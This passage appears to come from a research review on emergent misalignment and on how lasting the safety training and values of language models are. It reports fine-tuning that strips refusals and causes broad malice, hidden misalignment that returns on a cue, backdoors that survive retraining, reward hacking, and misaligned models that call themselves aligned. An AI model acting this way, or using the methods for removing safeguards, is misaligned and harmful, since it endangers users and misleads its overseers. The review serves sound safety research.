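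These results do not show whether the signal is early in the reply or spread through it, because Masud and Parvez grouped tokens by type and rarity and did not report their positions. Replies average about 60 tokens, so the mask covers about 24 per reply. Even if it always included the first five, most masked tokens would come later, but the effect could still depend mainly on those five. The most concentrated 5% is only three tokens per reply, which could all be in the opening or scattered throughout. A direct test would mask only the first five tokens in one run and five later tokens with similar scores in another.

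The masked models may also have failed to learn the bad advice. The top 10% of tokens account for half of the total increase, so the top 40% must account for at least two thirds, and masking them removes most of what the training would teach. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. On bad medical answers kept out of training, the masked Llama's perplexity was 12.5, compared with 6.3 after ordinary fine-tuning. Masud and Parvez note that most of this difference came from the masked kinds of words and little from medical vocabulary, but they did not test whether the masked models still gave bad medical advice.

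They suggest that the signal comes more from unwarranted certainty than from medical content. In Llama, words of certainty and reassurance were overrepresented among the highest scores even after controlling for rarity, but in Qwen rarity explained most of the effect. Their list of certainty words also includes words that can carry the medical content, such as "safe", "skip", "ignore", "unnecessary" and "not". In a sentence telling a patient that it is safe to skip a medicine, "safe" and "skip" make the advice bad, so masking such words removes much of the error along with the tone.

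### Defences during fine-tuning

Companies that let customers fine-tune their models have a practical reason to let a model learn a narrow task without becoming broadly misaligned. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to do this in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the 32B version on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. They measured how often the models gave misaligned answers to the eight questions usually used to test for emergent misalignment, in three formats, and to new questions from the training field. A good defence would lower the rate on the eight usual questions without lowering it on questions from the training field, where misaligned answers show that the model still learned the narrow task.

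The KL penalty adds λ times the divergence from the original model to the training loss. LDIFS instead penalizes the squared distance between the internal states of the original and fine-tuned models. Persona steering adds an "evil" direction e to the internal states during training, so that h becomes h + αe, and removes it afterwards. Because the direction already supplies the trait, the weights need to change less to produce it. Drake and Eberstadt found that subtracting a persona direction during training can increase misalignment, which is consistent with this explanation. Inoculation prompting supplies the trait through an instruction instead.

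The remaining defences mix in 5% extra examples from a general collection of harmless requests and answers. Kaczér and colleagues chose these either at random or by the score

s = (L_mis − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε),

where L_mis is the average loss of several misaligned models on an answer, L_aligned is the aligned model's loss, and ε is a small constant that keeps very low losses from distorting the ranking. An answer with losses of 1.5 and 1.0 scores about 0.5. High scores mark answers that misaligned models find unusually hard to predict. None of the misaligned models used for scoring had trained on the dataset being defended against.

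The table averages the results over the four datasets. Each underlying figure comes from a single run.

| Defence | Broad misalignment, 7B | Narrow misalignment, 7B | Broad misalignment, 32B | Narrow misalignment, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 30.3% | 44.4% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 18.7% |
| Feature-distance penalty (LDIFS) | 18.8% | 36.0% | not reported | not reported |
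| Persona steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 0.6% | 13.1% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 4.5% | 31.7% |
| Random harmless examples | 2.2% | 35.5% | 5.2% | 41.2% |
| Selected examples, refusals included | 2.3% | 36.4% | 11.3% | 41.5% |
| Selected examples, refusals removed | 1.0% | 36.3% | 4.5% | 40.7% |

The KL penalty prevented most broad misalignment but roughly halved the narrow behaviour. The drop in narrow behaviour is unsurprising because the researchers computed the divergence on the bad answers themselves. The balance depends on λ. For the 7B model trained on medical advice, λ = 0.03 halved broad misalignment without reducing the narrow behaviour, while λ = 0.3 nearly eliminated both.

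Penalizing changes to the features had no effect on either measure, even when the researchers varied the penalty's strength a hundredfold. The penalty probably did not constrain training much, so the result is weak evidence about whether misalignment requires a change in those features.

Persona steering preserved the narrow trained behavior on one dataset but nearly eliminated it on another. In the 7B model trained on insecure code, broad misalignment fell from 4.0% to 0.1%, while insecure or otherwise misaligned answers to coding questions stayed at about 51%. In the 32B model trained on bad medical advice, broad misalignment nearly disappeared, but bad medical advice also fell from 64.3% to 3.2%. Nadaf had the same problem when projecting out a persona subspace. The insecure-code result is clearer evidence that a model can learn a narrow behavior without the broad effect, although there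 was little broad misalignment to prevent.

Mixing in harmless examples preserved nearly all of the narrow behaviour. Selecting the examples helped in the 7B model, but in the 32B model, selected examples without refusals did only slightly better than random ones at the 5% level. Increasing the share of random examples also made the 7B model's answers less coherent, which mostly did not happen with selected examples.

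Some of the defences also interfered with harmless training. The KL penalty prevented the 7B model from learning arithmetic in which the symbols had new meanings, though it slightly helped with questions in Faroese. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised a smaller model's accuracy in mathematics from 66% to 91%, but adding strong persona steering reduced it to 38%. Mixing in harmless examples did not interfere with either kind of learning.

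A defended model may still be misaligned in some contexts. Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless data and inoculation prompts can leave misalignment that returns with a cue, and Kaczér and colleagues did not search for such cues. Early stopping has a similar weakness. When Schreiber and Goldstein tested early-stopped models with adversarial prompts, Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained insecure-code model, although DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as badly as its secure-code counterpart.

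### Protecting refusals and preventing broad misalignment

Mixing safety examples into fine-tuning began as a way to protect refusals. *Antibody* (2026) describes one such method, Lisa, which alternates between the customer's data and safety examples while limiting how far the weights drift. Mixing in examples also worked well against broad misalignment, but the useful examples were different. Many of the highest-scoring answers in the selection were refusals, because misaligned models had become less likely to refuse. These refusals were removed because they made answers to general questions less coherent, but removing them also lowered broad misalignment from 2.3% to 1.0% in the 7B model and from 11.3% to 4.5% in the 32B model. So training on bad advice weakens refusals too, but adding refusals to the mix is a poor way to prevent broad misalignment.

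Other defences protect only part of the model's output. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) picks the 50 tokens whose probabilities differ most between an aligned model and its base model on replies to harmful requests, and constrains them during fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues' constrained objective protects the first few token positions. Kaczér and colleagues tested neither defence, and their KL penalty applies to the whole reply. Fine-tuning a model on bad medical advice with the constrained objective would show whether protecting the opening of a reply is enough to prevent broad misalignment.

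Experiments on weights also separate the two failures. When Orgad and colleagues removed a small set of weights linked to bad advice before fine-tuning, broad misalignment fell in every case. It fell only occasionally, and by much less, when they instead removed the weights that support harmful answers to harmful requests. The comparison somewhat favours the bad-advice weights, because the researchers chose them using the same kind of data that later caused the misalignment. Still, if both failures depended on one mechanism, removing the harmful-answer weights should have reduced broad misalignment more consistently.

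They also found that removing refusal-related weights from just five to seven consecutive layers stopped refusals in the three models they tested. No comparably narrow band of layers controlled the production of harmful answers. Refusals can therefore be easy to disable even when the behaviour they prevent depends on many layers.

### Support for each account

Refusal unlearning gives moderate support to the readout account of lost refusals. Making refusals less probable in one area also weakened them in others, even though the models had no harmful content to learn from. We would expect this if many areas share a connection between recognising harm and refusing. However, we would expect much the same spread under the erosion account, and Mushtaq and colleagues did not test whether the models still recognised harm after unlearning. The experiment did not measure broad misalignment, so it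 gives almost no support to any account of it.

*TAME* provides only weak evidence for the persona account. Unwarranted reassurance plausibly signals a careless speaker, but the same words also convey the bad advice, and a model that never learned that advice would appear equally well behaved. The results are not evidence for or against token-position depth.

Of the defences, persona steering on insecure code provides the best evidence for the persona account. It prevented the broad effect and preserved the narrow one, as expected if a persona causes the spread. This support is moderate, since steering failed to separate the two effects for most of the bad-advice datasets. The success of harmless examples is harder to attribute to one mechanism. They could maintain the assistant's usual character, rehearse alignment that would otherwise wear away, or teach the model to behave badly only in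 the training field.

Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better initial alignment deteriorated more when trained on insecure code, which gives some support to the erosion account. The correlation between initial alignment and the change in alignment was −0.60 after they controlled for model size. But a model that starts with a higher score has more room to drop, and the researchers acknowledge that the pattern may reflect general sensitivity to fine-tuning.

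The weight-removal experiment is the strongest evidence against a single cause for both failures. It is consistent with lost refusals coming from a change in readout and broad misalignment coming from a change in persona, but it establishes neither explanation. The weights that Orgad and colleagues removed could support a persona or something less human-like that several kinds of bad advice have in common.

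## Values taught in mid-training compared with values taught later

In most of the experiments so far, developers taught safety after pretraining, while turning the model into an assistant. Values taught at any stage might be as easy to remove as this safety training, or only values taught this late. Studies of mid-training help to separate these possibilities. Mid-training is a stage between pretraining and assistant training in which the model is still trained to predict the text of documents, but developers choose the documents for a purpose. To teach a value at this stage, they train the model on reports and articles that express it, rather than on answers to users.

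### Compassion towards animals

In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested how well compassion towards animals survives later training. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model mid-trained on 3,000 synthetic documents about compassion. They fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness, such as summaries and answers to everyday questions, and another on 5,000 programming examples. They trained two more copies with reinforcement learning, one on 1,500 helpfulness prompts and the other on 1,500 programming prompts.

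The main test, ANIMA, consists of questions about situations that affect animals. A judge model passes or fails each answer on up to 13 criteria, such as whether the answer acknowledges evidence that the animals can suffer. A second test, MORU, covers broader moral questions, such as how to treat a grandmother with dementia.

| Training after mid-training | ANIMA, English | ANIMA, other languages | MORU, English |
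|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 38.6% | 58.0% |
| Helpfulness, supervised | 35.7% | 22.9% | 46.4% |
| Coding, supervised | 65.2% | 48.6% | 71.9% |
| Helpfulness, reinforcement learning | 15.4% | not reported | not reported |
| Coding, reinforcement learning | 30.3% | not reported | not reported |

In one question, a farmer asks about culling wild horses. The helpfulness model recommended culling and fencing and gave a price per head for shooting from the air. The coding model also listed culling, but discussed humane methods, fertility control and rehoming.

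Supervised training on code left compassion intact, since the five-point rise on ANIMA is within the range of chance. But reinforcement learning on code halved the score, so coding data is not always harmless. The two reinforcement learning runs used different reward models, so it is hard to attribute the difference between them to the subject of the data.

Part of the loss after helpfulness training may be due to general damage to the model. ANIMA includes control questions that test whether a model limits its concern to things that could plausibly suffer. The mid-trained model scored 56% on these, the helpfulness model 22% and the coding model 78%. In a small sample of the helpfulness model's answers, about a tenth were garbled.

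The study also didn't give the same later training to a model that hadn't been trained on the compassion documents, so it is unclear how much of the taught value remained. On an earlier version of ANIMA, an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.2%, and 17% to 20% after general instruction training. Some of the helpfulness model's 35.7% may therefore reflect compassion that survived the later training, although scores from the two versions of ANIMA are not strictly comparable.

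All the later training data was in English, but its effects carried over to questions in languages such as Arabic, Hebrew and Vietnamese. Seawell and colleagues take this as a sign that mid-training encoded compassion deeply. But the damage from helpfulness training also carried over, so the behaviour seems to depend on something the languages share, which later training can still change.

Seawell and colleagues also contrast ANIMA with MORU, where the coding model's 25.5-point lead in English disappeared when they added Malay and Hindi. But in that multilingual run, its lead was only 2.8 points even on the English questions, so the large English gap was not stable enough to support a contrast between languages. The researchers caution that their findings rest on one 8B model and one mid-training corpus.

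### Documents compared with example answers

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) compared two ways of teaching compassion to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They trained one copy on documents that associate AI assistants with compassion, and another on questions with compassionate answers. Both copies then went through ordinary instruction training. The table gives their scores on the earlier version of ANIMA.

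| Ordinary examples afterwards | Taught through documents | Taught through answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents had a much larger immediate effect, but their advantage had disappeared after 5,000 examples. Even the immediate effect is hard to attribute to the format, because the model trained on 5.12 million tokens of documents and only 0.19 million tokens of answers. Both scores rose between 2,500 and 5,000 examples, so the later scores probably also reflect general skill at answering questions. Because the starting model was already an assistant, the experiment compares teaching formats more directly than it compares training stages.

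### Safety judgements in the pretraining text

*Beyond Safe Data* describes a method that starts earlier, in pretraining. The researchers split documents into segments of about 100 words and used a small classifier to label each segment as safe or as unsafe with a category such as violence. They inserted the label after the segment and followed each unsafe label with an end-of-text marker, so that the model would learn to stop there. They trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of ordinary web text and then used the same format in assistant training.

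One comparison model had no verdicts in its pretraining text but received ordinary safety training afterwards. The other was SafeLM, an existing model of the same size whose developers had filtered and rewritten unsafe pretraining text. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the model trained with verdicts complied with 7% of harmful requests, while both comparison models complied with more than 75%. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, the model trained with verdicts complied with none.

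Those results depend on two safeguards that only a company that controls the model can impose. The company mixes about 30 of its own training examples into the customer's data, and it starts every reply with the token that opens a verdict. The comparison models also had the extra examples, but the opening token works only for a model that writes verdicts. With neither safeguard, harmful compliance rose to 20.75% after the mathematics training and 79.5% after the harmful training. Anyone who can download the weights can therefore remove most of the protection.

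Another comparison gives better evidence that the stage of training matters. A model that saw verdicts only in assistant training quickly stopped writing them under harmful fine-tuning, while a model that had also seen them in pretraining was more robust. The assistant-only model also recognised fewer unsafe replies, 80% against 91%. However, pretraining supplied far more verdicts on a wider range of subjects, so the benefit could come from the amount of practice rather than the stage.

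The same researchers tested whether developers could remove harmful text instead. They trained small models on an artificial world of drugs and their effects. Some models read that certain drugs cause heart failure but never saw text that started from heart failure and named a drug that causes it. After harmless fine-tuning, attempts to get such answers from these models still succeeded 43.2% of the time, compared with 2.2% for models trained with verdicts.

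Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, introduced refusals and rewritten harmful text after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining. With ordinary sampling, safety held up best under later mathematics training when these data began at about 20%. Starting at 0% gave the cleanest separation between safe and harmful text in the models' internal states. It also provided the most safety data, so a shortage of data can't explain why safety held up less well than with the 20% start.

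### Documents about well-behaved AI systems

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used pretraining to teach models how AI systems behave. About 1% of the pretraining text for their 6.9-billion-weight models was synthetic documents in which an AI system resists a temptation, such as a chance to avoid being shut down. When choosing between an aligned and a misaligned action, models trained with these documents chose the misaligned one 9% of the time, compared with 45% for models trained without them. After the same assistant training, and with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 9% with the documents and 34% without them.

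Inserting the documents early added little. After assistant training, 13.2% of choices were misaligned when the researchers had inserted documents throughout base-model training, compared with 15.2% when they had inserted them only in the last 1%, using about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. Further harmless fine-tuning on 728 million tokens did not return the models to their pretrained behaviour, contrary to what elasticity would predict.

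The documents did not prevent emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and every model became misaligned. No version of the pretraining data consistently gave better results than the others.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a test of the same kind of documents on a model similar in size to o4-mini. One version was trained on documents about good AI systems and another on documents about bad ones, and both then went through reasoning training. The two versions still answered multiple-choice questions differently, but they had similar overall scores on more realistic conversations and agent tasks. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) likewise describes the evidence for robustness to later training as mixed.

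A model's existing associations with a behaviour may affect how well training documents work. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained models on documents that present reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in how a task is scored, as acceptable. The models then described reward hacking favourably, but still became broadly misaligned after reinforcement learning taught them to do it. Inoculation prompting prevented this misalignment in the same setting. Jose and Stastny found that documents could add new associations predictably but struggled to override existing ones. Compassion towards animals may have been easy to teach because ordinary assistant training rarely covers it.

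### The value or its marker

Even if a lesson lasts through later training, it may be the wrong one. Suppose a patient always chooses doctors who take time to explain treatments, and these doctors all happen to be family doctors. An assistant might infer that the patient wants to be well informed, or only that the patient likes family doctors.

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen et al., 2025) tests how models resolve this ambiguity. Models saw 5, 20 or 40 choices by a user who always picked the option with the same value and the same surface feature. For example, the user might always choose an option that favors justice and is worded formally over one that favors avoiding harm and is worded informally. The models then had to predict whether the user would choose an informally worded option that favors justice or a formally worded one that favors avoiding harm. The first answer follows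 the value and the second follows the surface feature.

Nine models followed the value at an average rate of 0.30, and all scored below the 0.5 expected by chance. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Explicitly telling the models to follow the value raised the average only to 0.33, while step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 0.25.

The number of examples made almost no difference. As in the toy calculation about wrong car advice, data that fit two explanations equally well can't change their relative odds, so the test measures which of the two a model favours from the start.

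Following the surface feature isn't necessarily a mistake, because a formal tone is easier to detect than a commitment to justice. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't always reasonable to guess that the value explains the preference. They also put all the examples in the prompt instead of training the models on them, so their result shows what models infer from preferences and doesn't measure how durable trained values are.

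Depth can also mean whether a model has learned a value or only a surface feature that accompanied it. In the compassion experiments, the training may partly have taught a way of writing that the judge recognises. Brazilek and Tidmarsh's documents deliberately repeated phrases such as "welfare considerations" and "sentient beings", and ANIMA rewards answers that discuss animals' capacity to suffer. The same Gemini model wrote the documents and judged the answers. Models trained on its documents scored 46.7%, compared with 37.3% and 38.4% for models trained on documents written by two other models.

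Some evidence counts against that reading. Training on the animal documents also raised scores on a test of compassion towards people, even though the documents never mentioned people. A habit of mentioning animals would not explain this, but a habit of mentioning welfare might.

### What each account predicts about the stage

The erosion account predicts that values taught in pretraining should outlast those taught later. The lasting effect of Tice and colleagues' documents fits this prediction, but the absence of any return to pretrained behaviour does not. The rapid loss of compassion taught in mid-training also fits poorly. A defender of the account could reply that 3,000 documents are a tiny addition to pretraining, but then the amount of training explains durability better than the stage.

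If the persona account is right, whether training ties a value to the assistant's character should matter more. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that documents describing AI systems as compassionate had a larger effect than documents about animal welfare alone. Under the same account, later training on bad advice could also shift the character, as it may have done in Tice and colleagues' models.

The readout account predicts that early teaching can improve a model's recognition of harm while leaving the connection between that recognition and its behaviour vulnerable. Sam and colleagues' results fit this prediction, as do those in *Beyond Safe Data*, where better recognition did not protect a model whose weights anyone could fine-tune. The selection account holds that early documents make more behaviours available, but later training still determines which ones the model shows.

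The evidence comes mostly from small models and few training runs, but it favours the prediction that teaching values early helps them last without guaranteeing that they will. The content of later training seems to matter at least as much. Supervised helpfulness training weakened mid-trained compassion, but coding training did not. Similarly, training on Alpaca weakened refusals in Cao and colleagues' models, while training on school mathematics usually did not. Values taught through documents can therefore be as vulnerable to general instruction data as refusals taught in assistant training.

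## How each account fits the results and what would separate them

Values taught through documents can be as vulnerable to later training as refusals taught through example replies. According to the selection account, this is because both kinds of training add little to the model and mostly determine which of its pretrained behaviours appear by default.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The account grew out of the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023. As Vergara-Browne and colleagues describe it, the hypothesis is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. Zhou and colleagues had found that 1,000 examples were enough to make a pretrained model follow instructions well.

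*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) locates what alignment changes by having an aligned model write an answer, then checking how highly the base model ranks each token in it. According to *Nudging* (2024), large shifts occurred at only a small set of positions. *Nudging* applies a similar comparison to newer models and reports that the aligned and base models disagreed more often where the base model was uncertain.

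The hypothesis was hard to test because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". Critics pointed to tasks on which models kept improving with much more fine-tuning. Vergara-Browne and colleagues made the claim measurable with C(T_δ | θ), the length of the shortest program that does a task well enough with the model's help. The information that a model holds about the task is then

I(T_δ ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ),

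where C(T_δ) is the length needed without the model. In these terms, the hypothesis says that many useful tasks need a long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it.

The program can be a prompt, a small adapter, or a compressed set of examples used to fine-tune the model before it answers. The pretrained models alone solved 2.6% to 29.6% of a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%.

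Reaching the best possible score took much longer programs. For the pretrained Olmo3-7B, it took about 0.6 megabytes in mathematics and 3 megabytes in instruction following. For SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, it took about 6 gigabytes in mathematics. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) barely improved the score further, though the paper's conclusion gives the length as under a kilobyte.

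Part of the fall after post-training may reflect familiarity with the two tests, because the developers included training data for both in post-training. Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best mathematics score from 58.4% to 82.8%, so it did more than make an existing ability easier to reach.

### Short descriptions with wide effects

A short description can be easy to replace and still affect everything a model writes, because the pretrained weights supply the rest. Suppose a model can write as any of 1,024 equally likely characters. Naming one takes 10 bits, and the choice affects every answer. In the earlier toy calculation, each piece of wrong car advice multiplied the odds of a malicious character by ten, or log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of evidence. Three wrong answers therefore supply about 10 bits, enough to make one particular character about as likely as all the others together, and a few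 good answers can reverse the choice.

A character that gives bad advice only about cars takes longer to describe than one that gives bad advice about everything, because the description has to include the restriction to cars. If the restriction adds 7 bits, and each bit halves the initial probability, the car-only character starts out 2⁷ = 128 times less likely. Training on bad car advice doesn't change this ratio, because both characters would give that advice.

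Some earlier results look like short programs in this sense. The opening "I apologize, but I cannot" is 200 bits long, and it cut base Llama-2's rate of harmful answers to 2.1%. It is too crude to count as safety training, since it would presumably block harmless requests too. Broad malice also takes little information to specify. The persona direction that Nadaf added to an untouched model has 5,120 numbers per layer, or about 31 kilobytes for three layers at 16 bits per number. Adding it raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. When Li and colleagues told four models to act evil in a system prompt, the answers averaged 50 out of 100 for evilness, compared with 28 for copies fine-tuned on insecure code.

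A rule's shortness makes wide effects possible but does not guarantee them. An instruction to spell "colour" with a u, for example, changes little. A short rule can also be hard to overwrite. *Beyond Safe Data* cites backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off) that survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Later training replaces a choice easily only if the new examples are relevant to that choice.

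Some evidence also suggests that alignment training does more than select. Orgad and colleagues measured how much harmful output they could remove by deleting weights before ordinary abilities suffered. They could remove more from aligned models than from their base versions. In OLMo-3-7B, the amount they could remove rose gradually across successive versions, especially after preference training. They conclude that alignment training concentrates the production of harmful answers in fewer, more separable weights. They could not fully rule out that additional training of any kind has this effect, but Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had instruction training without explicit safety training, showed no such separation once they had disabled its refusals.

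### Where a new default takes effect

The selection account does not predict which subjects a change of default will affect. Li and colleagues supply part of the answer, arguing that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from training data. Their main test used 822 real chat prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. The closer a prompt was to the training data in the original model's internal states, the more malicious the model's answer tended to be after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, closeness did not predict malice (average correlation −0.07).

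The form of the data mattered as well as its content. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice. On average, the same content produced about half as much misalignment in code form as in advice form, perhaps because the test questions also call for advice or opinions.

They also found that misalignment does not always follow the same internal direction. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had one of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction instead raised it to 15.3%.

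The prediction is less precise than the correlations suggest, because Li and colleagues averaged malice over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer for each model. The contrast they found between fine-tuned models and models prompted to act as villains also varies by model. Under an evil system prompt, the correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.08 but ranged from −0.66 in Olmo to +0.69 in Gemma. In Olmo, the prompted model followed the same pattern as the fine-tuned one.

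Distance is also better at predicting where a model will misbehave than at explaining how. A question about investments may resemble one about medicine, but the resemblance alone does not explain why the model gives a malicious answer instead of a mistaken one. Explaining that still requires an account of what the model learned from the bad advice.

### The four accounts against the main results

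In the table, "predicted" means the result follows from the account as it stands. "Accommodated" means the account needs an extra assumption or has no bearing on the result. "In tension" means the account's defenders would have to weaken a central claim.

| Result | Erosion | Persona | Readout | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few steps of fine-tuning remove refusals | predicted | accommodated | predicted | predicted |
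| Models that stop refusing still separate harmful from harmless requests | accommodated | accommodated | predicted | predicted |
| Bad advice in one field causes malicious answers in others | accommodated | predicted | in tension | accommodated |
| Models without refusal training, including base models, become misaligned too | in tension | predicted | in tension | predicted |
| A few hundred harmless examples remove most misalignment | accommodated | predicted | accommodated | predicted |
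| Blocking a persona subspace during training prevents misalignment | accommodated | predicted | accommodated | accommodated |
| Hidden misalignment returns when a prompt resembles the training data | in tension | accommodated | accommodated | accommodated |
| Some misaligned models describe themselves as aligned | accommodated | in tension | accommodated | accommodated |
| Deleting weights behind harmful compliance seldom prevents broad misalignment | in tension | accommodated | accommodated | accommodated |
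| Pretraining on documents about well-behaved AI does not prevent misalignment | in tension | accommodated | accommodated | accommodated |
| Alignment training makes the weights behind harmful answers more separable | accommodated | accommodated | accommodated | in tension |

The erosion account fits the results worst. Its clearest problem is that Wang and colleagues found about as much misalignment in models that had never learned to refuse as in models that had. Another problem comes from Tice and colleagues, who pretrained models on documents about good AI systems. If narrow fine-tuning returned a model to its pretrained behaviour, these models should have behaved better after fine-tuning than the others did.

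Counting cells would be misleading, though. The persona account fits best on results it was partly designed to explain, and blocking the subspace in Nadaf's experiment also prevented the model from learning the bad advice. The selection account seldom conflicts with the evidence because it predicts so little about which behaviour training will select, and a result doesn't support an account that would have fit the opposite result equally well.

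Domingues and colleagues make a related complaint that each explanation of emergent misalignment rests on a different combination of code, data, models and training methods, so the published results cannot be used to test one explanation against another.

### Compatible accounts and the depth of values

The readout and persona accounts can both be right if they explain different failures. Harmless fine-tuning could weaken the connection between recognising harm and refusing, while training on bad advice could shift the character the model plays. Both changes could be forms of selection, since each makes an already available behaviour more likely. A limited version of the erosion account also fits, because training on bad advice weakens features of the normal assistant as well as strengthening malicious ones. The persona account conflicts only with the stronger claim that misalignment is just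 a return to pretrained behaviour.

This combination fits the evidence better than any single account, but its implications differ between values. If erosion explains the loss of a value, that value was a thin addition to pretrained behaviour and lasted only until later training outweighed it. If the persona account is right, a value is as firmly established as the character that holds it, but the model may need little training to switch from even a detailed, consistent character to another.

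The readout account implies that a model can still recognize harm after it has stopped acting on that knowledge, so this recognition is not evidence that the model still values avoiding harm. On the selection account, the capacities for both good and bad conduct may be deeply embedded in the pretrained weights, but the choice between them is shallow.

### Experiments that would separate the accounts

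Six experiments would put the accounts in more direct competition. Researchers have already run parts of several of them.

| Experiment | Erosion predicts | Persona predicts | Readout predicts | Selection predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start misaligned models' replies with harmless openings | Good behaviour mostly returns, as in base models | Malice often returns later in the reply | Openings matter mainly for harmful requests | No clear outcome |
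| Give bad advice to a model with deepened safety training | Misalignment is weaker or slower | Little difference | Refusals last longer, malice is unchanged | Little difference |
| Protect only the first tokens during narrow fine-tuning | Most misalignment disappears | Most misalignment remains | Refusals survive, malice remains | Misalignment remains if later words identify the same behaviour |
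| Apply frozen harm probes to misaligned models | States just before the reply move towards the base model's | A persona shift predicts malice better than a harm score does | The harm signal weakens just before the reply | Recognition survives |
| Block the persona subspace while training away refusals | Refusals disappear anyway | Refusals survive if one persona controls both failures | Refusals disappear anyway | Refusals survive only if compliance uses the subspace |
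| Give the same models both kinds of test | Both failures rise together | Bad advice raises both, harmless instructions mainly compliance | The two failures separate | The pattern depends on the data |

### Openings and later words

In the first experiment, researchers would fine-tune one copy of an aligned model on bad medical advice and another on good answers to the same questions. They would then measure how far each copy's predictions diverge from the original model's at each token of malicious answers to unrelated questions. They would also start replies from the copy trained on bad advice with the first 5, 20 or 40 tokens of a harmless answer and count how often the rest was malicious.

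The source of those openings matters because a misaligned model could notice that it didn't write them and behave well only in staged cases. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether models notice when someone else wrote text in their context. One control is to take the openings from the misaligned copy's own harmless answers.

Two studies have come close. Giordani scored a single harmful answer token by token, and the gap between the aligned and insecure-code models grew as the text became more violent, so it was not confined to the opening. Haseeb and Tahir scored pairs of misaligned and aligned answers under three models trained on bad advice. Fine-tuning had moved each model towards the misaligned answer in at least 49 of 50 pairs, and in 9 of 10 further pairs. They scored whole answers, so their result does not show where in the answer the change occurs.

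The third experiment in the table tests the same question by changing the training. Researchers would use Qi and colleagues' constrained objective to limit changes in a model's predictions for the first five tokens while it learns to give bad advice. In a comparison run, they would apply the constraint to five later tokens on which the unconstrained model had changed by a similar amount.

A constrained model might look well behaved only because it learned less from the fine-tuning. This problem affects the whole-reply penalty that Kaczér and colleagues tested, and perhaps the token masking that Masud and Parvez tried. To control for it, researchers should vary the strength of the constraint and compare models that give equally bad advice in the field they were trained on.

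Researchers could test deepened safety training by training one copy of a model on Qi and colleagues' recovery examples and another on the same number of plain refusals. They would then train both on bad advice, and further copies on good advice. The plain refusals control for the extra safety training, so any remaining difference would come from teaching the model to recover partway through a reply. Tice and colleagues' result doesn't answer this question because they deepened alignment by starting it earlier in training, not by extending it to later tokens.

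### Harm probes on misaligned models

A frozen probe at the end of a request would probably not separate the accounts. Base models already distinguish harmful from harmless requests, and all four accounts are consistent with that ability surviving. It would be more useful to measure at the last template token, just before the reply begins, and to include innocent questions that the model answers maliciously.

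Researchers would fit probes on an aligned model, freeze them, and apply them to copies trained on bad advice, good advice, insecure code and secure code. They would also measure, at the same token position, how far each copy's states move along a persona direction and towards the base model's states. They could then test which of the three measurements best predicts malicious answers to new questions. Cao and colleagues' request-length probe would again serve as a control.

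Cao and colleagues' template probe seems to track the model's inclination to refuse more than harm itself. On new collections of requests, it flagged 97% to 99% of the harmful ones, but also 47% to 83% of harmless ones written to look harmful. The probe at the end of the request flagged only 1% to 6% of those harmless requests, but it missed about half or more of the harmful ones.

Lee and colleagues have already applied frozen probes after fine-tuning on openly harmful data, and so have Zhao and colleagues. Cao and colleagues report that Zhao's team found the signal at the end of the request almost unchanged. Those models had learned to comply with harmful requests, which is different from being malicious without being asked.

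Probes could also test whether a misaligned model represents its own malicious answers as harmful. Zhang and colleagues measured harmfulness from template tokens inserted deep in a reply, and got nearly the same results whether or not the fine-tuned adapter was active during the measurement. If the signal stayed strong during malicious answers to innocent questions, the malice would be unlikely to come from a lost ability to recognize harm.

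### Persona directions and lost refusals

A version of Nadaf's experiment for refusal would block the persona subspace while the model trains on harmful requests with harmful answers, and again in a second run while it trains on everyday instructions. For comparison, it would also need to block a control subspace that carries as much of the model's state, and to test the model with the block both on and off.

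*BLOCK-EM* constrains selected features instead of removing the whole subspace. This reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% across six fields without harming performance on the training task, as long as training was not prolonged.

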